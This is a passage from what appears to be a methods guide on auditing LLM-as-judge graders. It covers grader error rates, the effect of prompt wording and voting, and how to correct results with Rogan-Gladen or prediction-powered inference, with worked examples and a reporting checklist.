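Essays and biology answers need more judgment than numbers do, so the ranking may not hold for numeric marking. But a numeric answer also has fewer parts to grade separately. Suppose the grader must answer yes to three separate questions to accept a response: whether the value is right, whether the unit is right, and whether the response commits to an answer. If it wrongly answers no to each question 3% of the time, and these errors are independent, it will reject 8.7% of correct answers. Separate criteria are still useful for showing which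 rule caused a rejection.

Evidence is mixed on whether asking the grader to reason before its verdict helps. Henkel and colleagues tried several methods on the roughly 1% of student answers that the tutoring service's program had graded incorrectly. The best method, asking a language model to reason step by step, graded 92% of these answers correctly.

Henkel and colleagues calculate that this would raise the service's overall accuracy from 98.7% to 99.9%. The calculation seems to assume that the model re-marks only the answers that the program marked incorrectly. In ordinary use, nobody knows which answers those are, so the model would also re-mark answers that the program marked correctly and could get some of them wrong.

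In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason in its output lowered its marking error. A related model that always reasons before it answers showed no comparable gain and sometimes did worse. The instruction for the soccer question requires much less output, only the final answer that the grader found. This short addition lets a person see whether a wrong mark came from misreading the response or from comparing the numbers incorrectly.

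### Wording that causes false rejections

A researcher who finds false acceptances may respond by telling the grader to be careful. Yue and Vance (2026) measured the effect of this request in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They had Qwen3.5-9B judge trivia answers from two smaller models without giving it reference answers. In the standard version, they asked the grader whether the answer was correct. In the strict version, they told it to accept an answer only if it "is fully correct and you are certain of it".

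| Source of the answers | Correct answers rejected, standard | Correct answers rejected, strict | All answers accepted, standard | All answers accepted, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 10.4% | about 70% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 12.6% | about 80% | 76% |

The strict wording raised the false rejection rate by about 1.5 percentage points for both models. The share of Llama's answers accepted fell by more than the extra false rejections can explain, so the wording must also have removed some false acceptances. Whether the strict wording is better overall depends on how many answers are correct, since false rejections do the most damage when accuracy is high.

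A stricter grader may also reject correct answers more often on some topics than on others. Yue and Vance made the same grader much stricter by raising the probability of "yes" required to accept an answer. At a threshold where it accepted only about 35% of Llama's answers, it rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the threshold was above 98%. In a study that compares topics, this would look like a gap in Llama's knowledge of history. Yue and Vance changed the threshold rather than the wording of the instructions, but instructions that demand certainty could plausibly have a weaker version of the same effect.

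Small changes in format also affect scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reversed the numbers in scoring rubrics without changing the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". The study converted the reversed scores back and compared them with the originals, and also ran the original rubric twice to measure how often scores changed anyway. In 30 of 35 combinations of grader and dataset, agreement with the original scores was more than two points lower for the reversed rubric than for the repeat run. GPT-4o-mini gave 90% of summaries the same score when it repeated the original rubric, but only 65% when the scale was reversed.

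That experiment used scales of five or ten points, so it doesn't show how graders treat a right-or-wrong verdict. It is still a reason to ask for the words "correct" and "incorrect" instead of 1 and 0, which a grader could confuse. However, Krumdick and colleagues found no meaningful difference when they repeated their grading of single responses with a rephrased instruction. Because it is hard to predict which changes of wording will matter, the grader should be audited again after any edit.

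### Testing instructions and votes together

If a researcher adds rules and switches from one vote to five at the same time, an improvement could come from either change. The researcher can separate the two effects by grading the same numeric answers under all four combinations of instructions (bare or full) and votes (one or five).

In an invented example, true accuracy is 70% and, as in the section on votes, 10% of the correct answers are in an awkward form. The grader rejects these awkward answers 90% of the time and rejects the other correct answers at random 5% of the time. Suppose the full instruction lowers the rejection rate for the awkward answers to 20%. Among the wrong answers, one in twenty is a near miss, and the new tolerance rule raises the grader's chance of accepting it from 30% to 60%. The grader accepts the remaining wrong answers 1% of the time.

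| Instruction and votes | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Signed error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, one vote | 13.5% | 2.5% | −8.7 |
| Bare, five votes | 10.0% | 0.8% | −6.8 |
| Full, one vote | 6.5% | 4.0% | −3.4 |
| Full, five votes | 0.7% | 3.4% | +0.5 |

Five votes remove about a quarter of the false rejections with the bare instruction and nearly 90% with the full one. Voting helps more with the full instruction because the grader rejects the awkward answers on fewer than half of its runs, so the majority is usually right. A researcher who tested voting only with the bare instruction might conclude that it wasn't worth the extra runs.

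The table also shows why each cell needs both error rates. The full instruction makes the grader more lenient toward near misses. It now accepts most of them, so voting hardly reduces that error. The signed error is only +0.5 points partly because errors in opposite directions cancel at this accuracy. The next thing to try is probably a narrower tolerance.

To run the test, the researcher first divides the audit questions into two halves, keeping all the responses to a question together. The researcher uses the first half to read errors, write rules and choose among the four combinations, then measures the final error rates on the second half, because rules written to correct the grading of particular answers will work well on those answers. If the researcher changes the instruction after seeing the results on the second half, they need new questions to measure the final error rates.

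Five runs with each instruction are enough to fill all four cells. The one-vote error rate is the average over the five runs, which is more precise than the rate from the first run alone. The five-vote mark for each response is the majority of its five marks. With 500 responses, this takes 5,000 gradings. The model, its version and its settings must stay the same throughout. The researcher should also break the results down by the study's conditions, since a rule about hedging will help most in the condition that produces the most hedged answers.

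If the full instruction works, the researcher can learn which additions matter by removing them one at a time, as the FactForm study did with its facts and its form. Testing every combination of seven additions would take 128 instructions.

The physics study covers some of these combinations. It reports errors for the individual graders and for all five together, with and without the official solution.

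| Average marking error | No solution | Official solution |
|---|---|---|
| One grader (average of the five) | 0.128 | 0.086 |
| Five graders together | 0.127 | 0.083 |

The solutions reduced the error by about a third, and combining the graders barely changed it. But Yeadon and colleagues combined the graders by averaging their marks, which can't reduce this kind of error on a right-or-wrong answer. If two of five graders wrongly give 1 mark to an answer worth 0, the average mark is 0.4, and so is the average error of the individual graders. A majority vote would give the correct mark of 0. The comparison therefore provides evidence about the solutions but almost none about voting. The combined figures also don't separate false rejections from false acceptances.

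## Carrying the audit over to other answers and correcting the result

Before using the numeric audit's error rates to correct the marks on explanations, names or proofs, the researcher has to check whether the rates apply to those kinds of answers.

### Do numeric error rates hold for other answers?

A grader can mark an answer such as "60 km/h" just by finding the final number and comparing it with the reference, but it has to follow every step to mark a proof. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that a correct final answer may hide invalid reasoning, so a grader can be nearly perfect on final numbers and still judge the working behind them poorly.

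The instructions often differ as well. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses different grading prompts for calculations and proofs. Under the proof prompt, the grader must be "extremely strict" and reject a solution for any gap in reasoning or any computational error, however small. Error rates measured with the calculation prompt may not hold for the proof prompt, even if the same model does the grading.

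Several AI graders are far too lenient with proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiribavandpour and colleagues collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Seven AI graders marked them, and expert mathematicians spent over 1,000 hours doing the same. Llama 4 Maverick had a false-positive rate of 74.8%, which presumably means that it accepted about three in four flawed proofs. Its scores and those of Qwen 2.5 Max also rose with the amount of mathematical typesetting in the proof. The researchers conclude that graders can reward a proof that has a rigorous-looking setup but never completes the deduction. They found that neither vague instructions nor a preference for proofs from related models explained the leniency.

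*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with written solutions from high-school exams. Four AI graders scored 224 student solutions using a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. The best grader gave the same score as the human experts on only 38% of the solutions and was at least two points off on 26%. When a second person marked 50 of the solutions, the two human scores matched on 82% and never differed by two points.

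These measures don't distinguish lenient errors from harsh ones, but Mao and colleagues also read the 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In 26 cases, the grader misjudged how heavily to penalize an error, often giving credit for steps that built on a wrong calculation. In another 20, it was too lenient about a logical gap, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved unusual formatting or skipped steps. So most of the large errors were probably lenient.

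A grader's accuracy also depends on who wrote the answer. The same four graders marked 224 solutions to the same problems that language models wrote in the style of students. Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts' score on 67.6% of these, compared with 37.7% of the real students' solutions. An audit on model-written answers may therefore overstate how well a grader will mark people's answers, even on the same questions.

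Graders aren't always strict with numbers and lenient with words. GPT-4o was too strict with explanations of fire-safety law, and graders that had only a list of reference answers were too strict with short trivia answers. Graders may reject correct explanations because these can differ a lot from the reference, and accept flawed proofs because these can look much like sound ones. But this reasoning isn't reliable enough to replace measuring the errors.

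### Marking a sample by hand

The researcher should have people mark a random sample of the non-numeric answers from every condition without seeing the grader's verdicts. A grader like Llama 4 Maverick could favor one prompt's answers if they contain more mathematical typesetting than another's.

Suppose Grader A, which rejects 15% of correct numeric answers and accepts 3.3% of wrong ones, also marks explanations. People mark 100 of the explanations and find 60 correct. The grader has rejected 3 of the 60 correct explanations and accepted 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so its false rejection rate is 5% and its false acceptance rate is 30%. Its signed error is +9 points, with a 95% interval from about +2 to +16. Applying its numeric error rates to the same explanations would have given an expected signed error of −7.7 points. The interval excludes zero, so 100 human marks are enough to show that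 Grader A is lenient with explanations even though it is strict with numbers.

With only 30 marked explanations, the margin of error would be more than 13 points either way. A sample that small is enough to detect a grader that behaves completely differently on explanations, but not a shift of 5 points.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn this check into a rule. They use responses from one model to learn how a cheap grader's scores relate to an expensive, trusted score. For each new model or prompt, they then obtain a few trusted scores and test whether the average remaining error is zero. If it is, they reuse the relationship; otherwise, they relearn it or decline to report an absolute score for that model or prompt.

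One test of this used responses to 4,961 prompts. The relationship between the cheap grader's scores and the trusted scores carried over to three other configurations but failed for one instructed to be unhelpful, where the scores predicted from it were 0.31 too high on average. The trusted scores came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the test shows whether the cheap grader can stand in for GPT-5, which may make errors of its own. Passing on a small sample is also weak evidence that the relationship carries over.

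If nobody can mark the other answers, the numeric audit still shows whether the grading pipeline works, how repeatable the marks are, and whether the study's effect appears on the numeric questions when the exact checker grades them, but it doesn't give error rates for the other answers.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

When the error rates apply, a researcher can use them to estimate the true accuracy from the measured accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula for this in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

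The derivation starts from the earlier formula for measured accuracy, written here with sensitivity and specificity:

measured accuracy = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

Collecting the terms that contain the true accuracy gives

measured accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true accuracy + 1 − specificity

and solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

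Grader A has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.967, and it accepted 60.5% of the answers in its audit. The corrected accuracy is (0.605 + 0.967 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.967 − 1) = 0.572 / 0.817, or 70%.

The match is guaranteed because the rates and the 60.5% come from the same 200 answers. The formula is useful when the grader marks new answers. For example, if Grader A accepts 52% of the answers in a new study, the corrected accuracy is 0.487 / 0.817, or about 60%.

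Using the wrong rates in the correction can make the estimate worse. Of the 100 explanations, 60 were correct, but Grader A accepted 69. Putting 69% into the formula with the rates from the numeric questions gives 80%, which increases the error from 9 percentage points to 20.

The formula can give impossible results. In the long run, a grader with a sensitivity of 85% can't accept more than 85% of answers, so if Grader A accepted 90% in some study, the formula would give 106%. Lee and colleagues cut such values off at 0% or 100%. A result well outside that range is also a sign that the rates don't apply to the study.

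**A small denominator makes the correction unstable.** The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by J magnifies chance fluctuations in the measured accuracy. A fluctuation of 3 points becomes 3.7 points for Grader A, whose J is 0.82, and 15 points for a grader with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, whose J is 0.2.

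The audit's own uncertainty also has to enter the interval, because the audit only estimates the two rates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy as approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / J²

Here m is the measured accuracy on n study answers, p is the corrected accuracy, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the audit set. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

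Suppose Grader A accepts 60.5% of 1,000 new answers. The corrected accuracy is 70%, with a margin of 6.5 points. If the researcher treated the audit's rates as exact, the margin would appear to be only 3.7 points. Lee and colleagues also adjust the formula for small audits by adding one imaginary success and one failure to each rate, which gives an interval from 63.4% to 76.9%. In their simulations, this interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval around the uncorrected accuracy almost never did, except where the two kinds of grading error canceled.

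About 60% of the variance here comes from the estimate of sensitivity, which is based on 140 correct answers. Marking unlimited new answers with the grader would therefore only reduce the margin from 6.5 to 5.3 points. Adding correct answers to the audit set would help more. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of audit answers between correct and wrong ones, which for Grader A gives about three wrong answers for every ten correct ones. They suggest first running a pilot with about ten of each kind to get rough rates.

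### Separate rates for each condition

When a study compares two conditions and corrects both with the same rates, subtracting one corrected accuracy from the other gives

corrected difference = measured difference / J

Shared rates therefore only undo the shrinkage from equal errors. They can't remove an invented difference, and they make it bigger.

In the earlier example, two prompts with the same true accuracy received different scores because the grader falsely rejected 5% of correct answers for one and 20% for the other, with no false acceptances for either.

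| | Number only | Full working | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 66.5% | 56.0% | 10.5 |
| Corrected with the average false rejection rate (12.5%) | 76.0% | 64.0% | 12.0 |
| Corrected with each condition's own rate | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |

Using separate error rates for each condition removes the false difference but makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 study answers and an audit of 140 correct and 60 wrong answers in each condition, the margin of error is about 8 points for the corrected difference, compared with 4 points for the measured one. The correction shows that the 10.5-point finding is unreliable, but a true difference of 5 points in either direction would still fit the data. Small audits can leave even more uncertainty, as with Crayton's corrected effect, which had an interval more than 30 points wide.

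### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The researcher has the grader mark all the answers and has people mark a random sample of them. Then

corrected accuracy = grader's average on the unlabeled answers + average of (human mark − grader's mark) on the labeled sample

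with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The second term is the signed error with its sign reversed. If Grader A accepts 62% of the unlabeled answers, and in the labeled sample people accepted 70% and the grader 60.5%, the corrected accuracy is 62 + 9.5 = 71.5%.

To compare conditions, the researcher makes this correction separately in each one. This removes the part of the measured difference that came from the difference in signed errors, regardless of why the errors differ.

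A later version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the grader:

corrected accuracy = human average on the labeled sample + λ × (grader's average on the unlabeled answers − grader's average on the labeled sample)

This is ordinary PPI when λ = 1 and uses only the human marks when λ = 0. The method chooses λ from the data to minimize the variance, so a poor grader gets little weight.

| | Rogan-Gladen | PPI and PPI++ |
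|---|---|---|
| Which answers need known marks | Any set on which the grader errs at the same rates as in the study | A random sample of the study's own answers |
| Labeled set has a different share of correct answers | Still works | Gives a biased result |
| Reuse for a new model | Possible if the grader's error rates stay the same | Needs new labels |
| Precision | Lower, and very poor when J is small | Higher, especially for PPI++ |

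The second row matters when a researcher wants to correct a study with an existing audit set. Suppose 70% of the audit answers are correct but only 30% of the study's answers are. Grader A would accept 27.8% of the study's answers. Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 30%. PPI adds the 9.5 points found in the audit and gives 37.3%, which is too high because a strict grader wrongly rejects fewer answers when fewer are correct. Lee and colleagues show this bias in simulations and prefer Rogan-Gladen for that reason. Labeling a random sample of the study's own answers avoids the problem, apart from ordinary sampling error.

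When both methods are valid, PPI is more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI's variance is lower than Rogan-Gladen's for any imperfect grader that is better than chance. It also proves that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be for right-or-wrong marks.

Their formulas show how much this matters for Grader A. Suppose people mark a random sample of 200 answers, the results match Grader A's audit set exactly, and the grader alone marks another 1,000 answers and accepts 60.5% of them.

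| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's marks, uncorrected | 60.5% | 3.0 |
| 200 human marks alone | 70% | 6.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70% | 6.5 |
| PPI | 70% | 5.4 |
| PPI++ | 70% | 4.5 |

The uncorrected estimate has the smallest margin, but its interval is the only one that misses the true value. Rogan-Gladen is no better here than using the 200 human marks alone. With PPI++, those 200 marks give about the same precision as 390 would without the grader.

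A weak grader may not be worth using. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% before the Rogan-Gladen estimate can beat the same number of human marks used directly, even with unlimited AI marks. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, met that standard. Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena data, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons (41 to 49 labels). Their 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By the textbook formula, the human labels alone would have given an interval of 26 points or less, so these graders seem to have added no precision. Marking against a reference answer should usually be easier than predicting which response people prefer, so a grader will often be more useful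 for that task.

**Reusing error rates across models can reverse a comparison.** Rogan-Gladen is attractive in practice because a researcher can measure a grader's error rates once and apply them to every new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. Mistral Large graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

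| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing the measured −12.7 by 0.38 gives −33, so the shared rates apparently came from Qwen's answers. Correcting with them made a wrong result much worse, and the interval made it look certain. Using separate rates for each model avoided this false certainty, but dividing by 0.09 produced an interval more than 100 points wide.

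PPI++ got the direction right but not the size. Chance error in the labeled sample could explain this, because PPI++ relies almost entirely on that sample when the grader is this poor. The estimate with a second grader, +13.7, was off by nearly as much, which would make sense if both estimates used the same labels.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them before using the same rates for both. In biology, the interval for the difference was far from zero, a clear warning against sharing rates. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet shared rates still made two nearly equal models look clearly different. Sharing rates can therefore be unsafe even when the difference in J isn't significant, particularly in a close comparison.

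A regression can estimate the grader's bias and the study's effect together. Dubois and colleagues propose a model of this kind for data that includes both human and AI marks. For right-or-wrong marks, it could be

log-odds of acceptance = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × condition + β₃ × grader × condition

where the grader variable is 0 for a person and 1 for the AI, and the condition variable is 0 or 1. β₂ is then the effect by human marks, and β₃ measures how much the AI changes it. Leaving out β₃ assumes that the AI's bias is the same in both conditions on this scale, which is the assumption most in need of testing. The advantage over PPI is that the researcher can add other terms, such as response length, and see which ones the bias depends on.

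### An apparent difference that correction removed

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example in which careful researchers would probably have published a false finding. The example uses 860 essays on four topics, written by students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay from 1 to 5, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47).

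Arawjo averaged the scores that six AI models from different companies gave the same essays. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average agreed with the human scores with a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial agreement". In an ordinary test on the AI scores, the difference between topics was highly significant (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. On average, the panel's scores were 0.15 too high for the topic "Being busy" and 0.06 too low for "Distance learning".

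Arawjo then used evalstats, a free program that applies PPI to common statistical tests. With the 120 human scores as the labeled sample, the overall difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31), and no two topics differed significantly. According to Arawjo, the correction mainly showed how uncertain the difference was, rather than reducing it to zero.

One corrected result could be luck, so Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of essays for the human scores. The uncorrected finding was the same every time because it doesn't depend on that sample. The corrected overall test was significant in 15 of the 300 repeats (5.0%), as expected at the 5% level. Both the overall test and at least one pair were significant in 11 (3.7%). Using only the human scores also gave 3.7%. These are not exact false positive rates, because all 300 repeats drew from the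 same set of essays and the topics' true averages differed slightly.

These were scores from 1 to 5, but right-or-wrong marks carry the same risk. In one of Arawjo's simulations with such marks, a biased grader with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false positive about 37% of the time.

Correction can also recover an effect that grader bias hides. In a simulated example, a new prompt improved feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the grader gave longer feedback higher scores. The uncorrected difference was −0.08 points. With 15 human scores per condition, the corrected difference was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Correction changed the verdict in about 63% of 60 simulated repeats, so 15 scores often weren't enough.

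Arawjo recommends at least 30 human marks per condition and treats 15 as the minimum. If the same questions appear in every condition, people should mark answers to the same sample of questions in each. As in any audit, the researcher must not use these marked answers to improve the grading instructions, because the correction would then be too small.

If a grader matches every human mark in a small sample, PPI would estimate its error as zero, with no uncertainty, even though 30 matches out of 30 are compatible with an error rate of 10%. Arawjo's temporary remedy is to add one imaginary false rejection and one imaginary false acceptance to each condition's labeled sample and to disclose the addition.

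### Regrade, correct, restrict or withdraw

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The errors have a cause that can be fixed, such as a parser fault or a missing tolerance rule | Fix it, regrade every condition and measure the error rates again |
| Errors remain, but each condition has a labeled random sample and J is high | Correct the result |
| The effect holds under the exact checker, but the other answers have no human marks or the corrected interval is too wide | Restrict the claim to the exactly checked questions |
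| The effect disappears under a sound exact checker or human marks | Withdraw the claim |

Regrading comes first because it takes little effort when the study has stored its responses, and every correction works better with a more accurate grader. If only a few hundred answers have no exact mark, people can mark all of them, and no correction is needed.

There may still be an effect when the corrected interval includes zero. If the uncorrected difference was 10 points and the corrected one is 6, with an interval from −3 to 15, researchers should report the result as inconclusive. They can then collect more human marks or drop the claim. If the corrected interval runs from −1 to 1, there is good evidence that any effect is small.

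The researcher should choose the correction method before seeing the corrected results. Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ can give quite different estimates when the grader is poor, as they did in biology, and Fiedler warns against picking whichever is most favorable. When J is low or differs a lot between conditions, it is better to weaken the claim.

### What to report

Fiedler and Arawjo both provide checklists for studies that use an AI grader. Combined with the needs of a numeric audit, they come to this:

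- **Grader:** the exact model version and its settings.
- **Instructions:** the full text, including whether the grader saw a reference answer.
- **Votes:** the number per answer, the voting rule and the treatment of missing votes.
- **Error rates:** false rejections and false acceptances in each condition, as counts with intervals, plus the exact checker's coverage.
- **Audit set:** how the researcher chose the answers (at random, balanced or for difficulty), who or what marked them, how well the human markers agreed, and whether anyone used the same answers to write the instructions.
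- **Result:** the estimate and interval before and after correction, the method, and whether the conditions shared error rates. The interval should include the uncertainty from the audit.

For the invented comparison of two prompts, a short version might read:

> One model (version and settings in the appendix) graded 1,000 answers from each of two prompts, one asking for only a number and the other for full working. It graded each answer once, with the reference answer in its instructions. Two people also graded a separate random sample of 200 answers per prompt. In that sample, the model rejected 7 of 140 correct number-only answers and 28 of 140 correct full-working answers, and it accepted none of the 60 wrong answers under either prompt. Measured accuracy was 66.5% for the number-only prompt and 56.0% for the full-working prompt, a difference of 10.5 points (95% interval 6.3 to 14.7).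 After a Rogan-Gladen correction using each prompt's own error rates, accuracy was 70% for both, a difference of 0 points (−8 to +8).
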